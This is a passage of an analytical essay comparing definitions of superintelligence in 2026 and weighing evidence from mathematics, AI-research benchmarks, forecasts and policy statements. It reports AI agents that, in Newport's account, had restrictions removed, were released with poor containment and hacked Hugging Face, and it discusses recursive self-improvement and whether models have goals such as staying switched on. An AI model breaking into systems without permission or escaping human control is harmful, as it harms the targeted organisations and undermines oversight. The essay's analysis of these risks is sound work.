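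The analogy supports giving advanced agents their own rules. Two of the foundation's concerns are that an agent could help someone break public-key encryption, or could work inside a government computer system while secretly serving someone else, and a spam filter can do neither. But the analogy does not help a regulator decide where the new rules should begin. Anderson's levels are fairly easy to tell apart, while AI systems have improved gradually, and Hammond gives no test for deciding which agents are persistent or expert enough to fall under them.

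The foundation politely disagrees with the order's use of the new name for any old algorithm, and recommends that "this and any future presidential administration" avoid the practice. The same post somewhat undermines this advice by offering a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" everywhere on the internet, presumably including in articles about spam filters.

### China and Britain describe the danger

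On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards can apply to any AI product. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further.

The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

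The essay's warning is about an intelligence explosion, which Good expected once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. The warning does not depend on the word "superintelligence", but it comes much closer to the word's usual meaning than the American order does.

The essay is evidence against a common argument for racing, which is that nobody in Beijing takes the danger seriously. At least some people with access to the party's most important journal do, and its editors were willing to print the essay. But an essay in a party journal is not government policy, and it does not commit China to slowing down. Chinese officials also have some reason to favour international rules that would restrain the leading American companies, because China's own developers trail them.

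On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's post appeared, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the call under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, a process called recursive self-improvement. His warning, like the one in the Qiushi essay, is about runaway improvement and does not depend on the word "superintelligence".

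A rule about human control has some advantage over a rule about superintelligence. To enforce a rule about superintelligence, somebody has to decide how smart is too smart, and after September "superintelligence" no longer meant the same thing in Washington as elsewhere. Under a rule about human control, officials can at least investigate now whether people are still directing a company's AI research and could stop it. That is also hard to establish, because people may formally approve each step while relying on AI for every judgement that matters.

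Burnham wants to turn the principle into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated British AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come first.

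That order of events makes British rules depend on other countries. The G20 normally works by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. The Qiushi essay suggests that China might agree to some language about the danger. The United States will be harder to persuade, because Kratsios told the Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international structures for AI. A compact that only states principles might avoid his objection, but it would have no more force than the accord the six executives signed.

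## The stated definitions compared with what AI could do by late 2026

Whether superintelligence already existed in December 2026 depends on the definition. Hammond, at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks today's best models qualify. Under the US government's usage, a spam filter also qualifies. Bostrom's definition is much harder to meet. The companies that say they are building superintelligence have mostly not said what would count as success.

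### Eight definitions

| Who | Compared with | Range of tasks | Could a test show that it had been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The best human brains | Practically every field | Only roughly, because "much smarter" has no threshold |
| Superintelligence Statement | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Only roughly, because "significantly" has no threshold |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not stated. Sutskever has compared it to a very able student | Any job, once learned | No agreed test, though one could try teaching a system new jobs |
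| OpenAI | AGI in 2023, "people" in 2026 | Not stated | No |
| Meta | Not stated | Helping one person with their own goals | No. Its Personal Superintelligence Index has no pass mark |
| Microsoft | Doctors, in its main example | Particular problems, such as diagnosis | Yes for performance on one problem, no for "always serves people" |
| SoftBank | One human, times 10,000 | Not stated | No, because the number has no unit |
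| Alibaba | Humans in general | Not stated | No, though one could look for AI that improves itself |

Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI, Meta, SoftBank and Alibaba give no testable definition of superintelligence. Microsoft, the sixth company, is a partial exception, because anyone can compare a diagnostic system with doctors. OpenAI's founders came closest to something measurable in 2023, when they compared future AI's output with that of a huge corporation, but they did not say superintelligence begins at that level. OpenAI now prefers to measure log-perplexity, which compares models only with each other.

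None of the eight currently compares superintelligence with humanity as a whole, though Masayoshi Son did in 2023. "All humans" in the Statement more naturally means each person separately, though it could mean everyone working together.

Showing that AI doesn't meet Bostrom's definition or the Statement's is much easier than showing that it does. If good professionals still beat the best AI at one large group of cognitive tasks, neither definition is met. Showing that a system meets either one would require a list of nearly all cognitive tasks, a fair test of each, and a decision about how large the system's lead must be. The tests are also getting harder to make. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

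Passing a famous test may not settle much either. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, "went whooshing by" and daily life mostly continued as before.

### Mathematics

AI most clearly outperforms people in mathematics. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top hundred had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four, so the recent annual rate is sixteen times the old record.

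On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not just good at finding counterexamples.

AI has outperformed the whole mathematical profession on this measure, which is much harder than outperforming the best mathematician. But the solutions djbinder describes include some by people who relied heavily on AI, as Alpöge did, whereas Bostrom's definition is about what the machine can do by itself.

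In October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal for research at this level.

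The model fully solved only about 6% of the problems posed, but no one had solved any of them before. A mathematician who spent three hours on each would presumably have scored close to zero.

The search for elliptic curves of unusually high rank, a measure of how rich an equation's rational solutions are, gives better evidence of limits. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, said in a headline that the race "shows AI's current limits".

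Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, which also includes deciding what is worth proving and understanding why it is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He was sure that uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers, but they had hardly begun to do so. It is fair to call AI superhuman at solving open problems, but calling it superhuman at mathematics as a whole goes slightly beyond the evidence.

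### AI research

OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

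Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that the figures could understate the real gain if researchers gave agents harder jobs as the agents improved, or overstate it if researchers learned which jobs suit agents. Agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that a researcher could finish in a morning. Even so, when a survey posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

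Those tasks mix two skills, writing code and deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure the second separately. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results come from how the Researcher chooses and interprets experiments.

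The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same Coder with the same limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat.

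The main score is a "compute multiplier", the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably better than the experts, but it is unclear by how much. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

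Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how long it took, and that score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore in how soon models reach good results. Definitions of superintelligence are mostly about how good a mind is, so the slower trend seems the better guide to them. The faster trend matters more for recursive self-improvement, which depends on research speed.

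Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problem each time, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, both of which much research lacks.

METR has also studied the effect of AI on one developer's overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra, who did not work on the report, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping:

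1. A model's capabilities depend on better methods and on more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done. Two to three times the progress then needs four to nine times the work.
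3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. The calculation is rough, and METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative. But if the calculation is even half right, AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI, with people still directing it.

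### Choosing what to study

AI does worse when it has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. People agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs of proposals, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done barely better than guessing.

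In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions about as well as people, but did much worse than people on concrete approaches.

Neither test could show that AI is superhuman, because both give points for agreeing with people. A model with better judgement than the whole field would lose points whenever it was right and the field was wrong. The tests can show that AI falls short, as it does for now, but a model that closed the gap would need a different kind of test.

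*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing models with one leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

### When forecasters expect the rest

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

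The milestone is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition in one way, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is well short of the best. But AI must reach that level in every such occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where it takes longest. The panel answered in April and May, before nearly all of the mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

Superforecasters' recent record on AI is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because a group that misjudged 18 months of progress could still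 be right about the 2040s.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters are at the other extreme. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds that a lesser milestone, AI that could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. They now think it will probably come in 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so their forecast depends heavily on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

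### Which definitions AI meets

AI does not meet Bostrom's definition or the Statement's, both of which cover nearly everything people do with their minds. It greatly exceeds the best humans at solving open mathematical problems and at a few other things, such as predicting protein structures. But unaided agents still fail at much of an AI researcher's routine work, and models are poor at choosing research questions. These are too large a part of intellectual work to count as minor exceptions.

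Microsoft's definition is partly met. The company's diagnostic system beat doctors working alone on a set of difficult cases, but nobody has solved the alignment problem of making sure that a system always serves people.

Alibaba's definition is at most partly met. Its roadmap ends with AI that improves itself and surpasses humans. If METR is right about Anthropic, self-improvement has begun, though people are in charge of it. AI has surpassed humans only in some areas.

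The other four definitions cannot be judged. Son's figure of 10,000 has no unit. Meta and OpenAI have not said what would count as superintelligence, so either could claim success at any time, or never claim it, without contradicting anything it has published. Sutskever's description of a machine that can learn any job is more promising as a test, but Safe Superintelligence has not released a system to apply it to.

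Both sides can cite these mixed results. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can point out that a few years ago people mocked these models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. The weak results are also improving, with success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripling in seven months. AI also doesn't have to be good at everything to speed up its own development.

A sceptic can answer that AI is strongest where a computer can check the work, because developers can then train it on enormous amounts of reliable feedback. No computer can check whether a research question is a good one to choose. Experts have also misread a success like this before, when they expected a chess-playing machine to have the core of human intellect.

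The chess comparison is weaker than it used to be, because a single language model can now write proofs, design experiments and program. But easy checking does not explain everything either, since OpenAI's agents got the code that serves a model right only a quarter of the time, even though engineers can readily test it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether skill learned where answers are easy to check carries over to work where they are not. A model trained mainly on mathematics and code that chose research questions better than the scientists in the field would be strong evidence that it does.

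## Whether the industry's goal answers the charge of idle speculation

By late 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but it was still poor at choosing what to study. Some people argue that superintelligence is not idle speculation, whatever AI could already do, because rich companies are trying to build it. The companies' goal does make superintelligence a practical matter, but it is weak evidence that anyone can build it.

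### The argument and the people who use it

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Well-funded developers are trying to build superintelligence.
2. If well-funded developers are trying to build something, discussing it is not idle speculation.
3. So discussing superintelligence is not idle speculation.

Few people make the argument this directly. The preamble to the Superintelligence Statement comes close by citing the companies' stated goal to justify a prohibition. Jacob Coxon came closer when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance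 of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, quotes both of them in reply to left-wing critics who regard such warnings as advertising. But Phillips relies more on sources outside the industry, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who sees AI as a danger to banking systems. Citing them is a better argument than citing the companies' ambitions, because a central banker does not sell AI.

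The first premise is true, provided that "superintelligence" keeps its usual meaning. That meaning covers what OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and Anthropic are pursuing, although Anthropic avoids the word. It doesn't cover Meta's glasses or the US government's spam filters. More companies have since joined the pursuit. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself. Google is backing another new company, Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

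The second premise is the weak point, because "idle speculation" combines two complaints. A question is idle if nothing depends on the answer, and speculative if there is little evidence for any answer. Money can make a question matter, but it doesn't provide evidence for an answer.

### Idle

The industry's goal answers the charge that speculation about superintelligence is idle. Companies are building data centres, members of Congress have written a bill, and researchers have changed jobs, all because of that goal.

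These effects follow from people's belief in superintelligence and would happen even if it were impossible. That makes the question more pressing, since anyone whose savings or electricity bill depends on the belief has a reason to ask whether it is correct. Policy depends on it too. In its 2025 recommendations, OpenAI proposed minimal extra regulation for AI at roughly its level then, but thought that typical regulation could do little about a superintelligence that developed and spread at unprecedented speed.

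The pursuit of superintelligence can matter even if superintelligence is out of reach, as the computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that if it is, developers are many key innovations away from it. He nevertheless blames the goal for the summer's attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence, so it took a common kind of AI agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of them with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

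Newport's account of OpenAI's motives relies partly on unnamed sources, and he admits that the company's interest in selling shares may have played a part. But his general point is sound. A failed attempt to build superintelligence can still do a lot of damage, and so can a partial success, such as a system that is superhuman only at breaking into computers.

### Speculative: some things that people tried to build

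The charge that superintelligence is speculative is about whether it can be built, and the companies' intentions are much weaker evidence on that question. People with money and talent have set out to build many things, and only some of them worked.

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn cheap metals into gold. They had royal patrons, and Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, held the alchemist Johann Böttger captive in the hope of getting gold from him. Böttger instead helped to work out how to make the hard white porcelain that Europe had been importing from China. The alchemists' goal was physically possible, and physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from bismuth and from lead in particle accelerators. But alchemists could not have done this however much money their patrons gave them, because the method requires changing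 the nucleus of an atom, and nobody then knew that atoms had nuclei.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer comparison. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. It spent more than 50 billion yen, mostly on machines that ran many logical deductions in parallel. The machines worked but fell far short of the project's larger aims, and ordinary commercial processors soon matched their performance. Today's language models converse and translate very well, using a method the project did not pursue.

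The United States and Britain responded to the Japanese announcement by starting large computing programmes. Someone in 1984 could have cited the three governments' programmes as evidence that intelligent machines were near, even though two of the governments were largely reacting to the third. AI companies also watch each other, so the fact that five developers share a goal does not amount to five independent judgements that it is achievable.

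The Manhattan Project is the obvious example on the other side. It cost about $2 billion and built the first atomic bombs in roughly three years. But the physicists had strong evidence before they spent most of the money. German chemists had split uranium atoms in 1938, and experiments soon showed that each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of one kind of uranium. Their figure was far too low, but physicists knew from the theory what to measure next. By the end of 1942, Enrico Fermi's team had produced a controlled chain reaction in Chicago.

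The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the atomic bomb to make a related point in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Before the first test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not. AI has no comparable theory. Developers can measure how well a base model predicts text, but Jakub Pachocki does not know which abilities OpenAI's models will gain as their scores improve.

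AI in 2026 seems to fall between the Japanese project and the American one. Like the Japanese engineers, its developers lack a theory that connects what they do to the result they want. But they have machines that already exceed people in some fields and improve every few months, and neither the alchemists nor the Japanese engineers had anything comparable. The promising cases differ from the hopeless ones in the evidence people had before the money arrived, and the size of the budget is a poor guide to which is which.

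### How far a declaration should change someone's mind

A declaration is still some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

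Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is feasible within a few decades, which means odds of 1 to 9. A large technology company then declares that superintelligence is its goal. The reader thinks the chance of such a declaration was 60% if the goal is feasible and still 40% if it is not, because the declaration attracts attention either way. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the reader's odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

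Now suppose the company does something expensive that would be pointless if the goal were out of reach. The reader gives this a 40% chance if the goal is feasible and a 10% chance if it is not, so it is four times as likely if the goal is feasible. Starting again from a 10% chance that the goal is feasible, the reader's estimate rises to about 31%, or odds of 4 to 9.

| Belief beforehand | After a declaration (ratio 1.5) | After a costly commitment (ratio 4) |
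|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

The first row shows why a firm sceptic can reasonably remain sceptical despite the billions of dollars going into superintelligence. The same spending can make someone who starts at 50% fairly confident.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several companies' commitments is valid only if each company would have made its decision regardless of the others. In that case, three costly commitments with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64 and raise the reader's probability from 10% to 88%. If the second and third companies were copying the first, the probability should be not much above 31%, the figure for one commitment alone.

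Results can matter more than either kind of signal. If a reader who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of being feasible saw an achievement they thought ten times as likely in a world where it is, their estimate would rise to 53%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be such an achievement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that people had named this mathematical result more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at making AI. A reader who doubts that mathematical skill carries over to other work should treat the proof as much less than ten times as likely in a world where superintelligence is feasible.

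### Naming a lab, spending money and asking for limits

The right ratio for a signal depends on what a company gains from sending it when the goal is out of reach.

Naming a lab after superintelligence takes almost no effort and helps with recruitment, investors and the press. Making predictions is just as easy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, compares two of Musk's in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). In April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered each time to bet a million dollars against the prediction and got no answer. Musk faced no visible consequences for missing the first date, so the second one carries little information.

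A company's spending is better evidence than its stated goal, but only if the company would lose the money by failing to build superintelligence. Meta could still use its data centres for advertising, but Safe Superintelligence has nothing else to sell, so investing in it is closer to a pure bet on superintelligence.

Even investors making a pure bet may think it will probably fail. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, written for Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall describes how venture capitalists back ten small groups with almost absurd plans because one of them might succeed. An investor who expects thirty times the money back on success will profit on average even if the chance of success is only 5%, since 30 × 5% is 1.5. The billions invested in Safe Superintelligence therefore show only that some investors think it has a non-negligible chance of success.

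An AI company can ask to be limited without sacrificing much, although the request looks like the strongest signal of seriousness because companies do not normally ask governments to slow down their products. A company that is ahead may gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position, a request does not constrain the company until a government grants it, and warning that a product may be too powerful also promotes it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, acknowledge that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

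One way to judge how serious a company is about a policy it supports is to check whether the policy would hurt the company. By that test, Amodei's support for chip export controls is weaker evidence than his support for making AI companies pay for harm they carelessly cause. OpenAI's eleven-day pause delayed the company immediately, though not by much.

Coxon's resignation was a bigger sacrifice than any of these, relative to what a single employee has. It is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that Coxon was right about the machines. People inside the companies see models that nobody else has seen, so their beliefs deserve some weight, though their exact figures deserve less. Marshall questions where the staff's probabilities of extinction come from, and he agrees with Marcus that most of the people offering them know very little about the fields, such as biology, in which they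 imagine the catastrophe starting.

A call for limits should therefore do a lot to convince people that a company's staff are worried. A ratio closer to 1.5 than to 4 seems right for the narrower question of whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

### Incoherent

The companies' goal does not answer the charge of incoherence, because people can spend years on a goal that makes no sense. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. Their dedication was not evidence of whether it could be done, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it was impossible.

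If anything, the companies have made the critics' case stronger by using "superintelligence" so loosely that it can refer to a pair of glasses, a number with no unit or a very able teenager. Its meaning has since become even broader. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose that AI systems and human researchers improve each other until both have a safer superintelligence "through their symbiosis". In their usage, a person can be part of a superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, who had called the concept "incoherent or impossible", ended a keynote lecture in July 2026 with his own vision of "co-superintelligence".

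In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that the vocabulary does harm by distorting how people understand computer systems, and that people on both sides are "trapped in a world of broken metaphors".

These critics are right that the companies use "superintelligence" loosely, but the term can still be used carefully. Physicists still know what they mean by "quantum" even though advertisers use the word to sell dishwasher tablets. Bostrom's definition is vague about how far a machine must surpass humans, but it is not incoherent.

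People who worry about AI can also make their case without the word "superintelligence". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* based their warning on automated AI research, which people can look for and partly measure. An argument based on AI's ability to hack networks or help design a pathogen would not need the word either.

A different charge of incoherence concerns machines' goals. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe a model as having a goal because this predicts its output well. Seymour thinks that the people warning of extinction then mistake this description for a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

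Seymour has identified a real ambiguity, but it matters less than he thinks. If describing an agent as pursuing a goal correctly predicts that it will break into another company's computers, that company needs better security whether or not the agent has an inner life. The description might fail in new situations, which would be a good reason to doubt predictions about much more capable systems. Whether it does is a question for experiments, and defining "goal" cannot settle it.

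### Unhelpful for policy

The industry's goal only partly answers the charge that talk of superintelligence misdirects governments. If companies are trying to build something they describe as a threat to human control, a government can hardly ignore them, but their goal does not establish what the government should do.

Many critics in 2026 argued that talk of extinction crowds out harms that AI already does. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that people are being asked to choose between apocalypse and redemption, and so to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich. Futrelle (2026), also writing from the left, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day.

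There is some evidence that worry about extinction does not crowd out other worries about AI. Extinction dominated the AI news in September. In November, according to Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's own podcast, American voters "widely rejected AI boosters and data center buildout" (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026)), so they evidently still had attention for data centres. Extinction could still crowd out other concerns in Congress or in research budgets, where time and money are more limited.

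Phillips compares the critics' reasoning to a misreading of the boy who cried wolf. The villagers had good reason to be tired of false alarms, as people do after the Y2K bug and the panic about tiny self-copying robots turning the world into "grey goo", but a wolf did come in the end. The comparison shows that a true alarm can follow false ones, but it is not evidence that this alarm is true.

Newport avoids the dispute by arguing that governments should intervene because AI companies behave recklessly, whatever they end up building. A rule on containing experimental agents would be useful both to people who fear extinction and to people who fear more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But people who think superintelligence is a fairy tale have little reason to support the larger proposals, such as a permanent ban on it or an international authority to enforce one.

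### Promotional

Citing the companies' declarations cannot refute critics who call superintelligence a sales pitch, because those declarations are what the critics are complaining about.

In 2026 critics extended the charge from promises to warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour applies it to people such as Hubinger. He accepts that they believe what they say, but argues that their belief also justifies their work, because they can claim that somebody worse will build the technology if they don't. The warnings also promote the technology to investors as enormously important. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) had described the same combination, with technology leaders presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only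 people who can make it safe.

The critics' best reply to the campaign for a ban is that it gives the companies free publicity. The preamble to the Superintelligence Statement repeats the companies' claim that they may build superintelligence within a decade, and Senator Sanders's supporters repeat it in speeches. This could make the companies look like a good investment to people who know nothing else about them.

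The argument that extinction warnings help sell AI is a fair caution about their side effects, but a claim that helps sales can still be true. Using extinction as an advertisement could also hurt a company, because a public that fully believed the warning would demand a ban on the product. Sanders's bill would send people to prison for building it. Amodei opposes a halt and the AI companies are not campaigning for the bill, so the warnings clearly diverge from the companies' commercial interests here.

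### What the critics said in 2026

Narayanan has changed his position the most, though not on the main question. He told a machine-learning conference in Seoul on 9 July that the normal-technology view is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). He and Sayash Kapoor had put this exception in a footnote in 2025, but in Seoul he included it in his opening summary. He also said that they are "not AI skeptics" and that he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but is not very worried about it. He does not think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

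In September, Narayanan gave his reasons in a note on a chart Anthropic had published showing how much of the company's work AI does. He thinks people too readily assume that delegating tasks to AI leads to automating tasks, then whole processes, and then to faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, when any of these steps can fail. His first example is programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear that users have gained much, and the teams still need people. His second is science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed. He suggests that if everyone consults similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike and slow collective progress further.

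He expects people to keep doing the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. A closed loop in which AI improves AI without people could remove the bottleneck, and he thinks regulating this loop is more important and more practical than regulating superintelligence or training compute.

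That last suggestion is a significant change, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said little about recursive self-improvement in 2025. Narayanan still does not think superintelligence is close, and he argues that even a closed loop would not necessarily produce it. But he, Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are now all worried about the same process. One step he describes also looks better supported than it did in September, since METR later concluded that AI was probably the main thing sustaining Anthropic's faster progress.

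Bender and Hanna have not changed their position. On 17 September 2026, they and Decca Muldowney published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for people alarmed by the news. It describes a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". It repeats a line from Bender and Hanna's 2025 book calling the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent, and recommends an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". In their view, policymakers who take the scenarios seriously are falling for a story that serves the largest technology companies.

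The critics accept that insiders believe the claim, which complicates the charge that it is a sales pitch, though people do sell things they believe in. Calling the evidence nonexistent is harder to defend, because the agents did hack Hugging Face. However that incident is described, it is evidence of what AI agents can do without permission, but it falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

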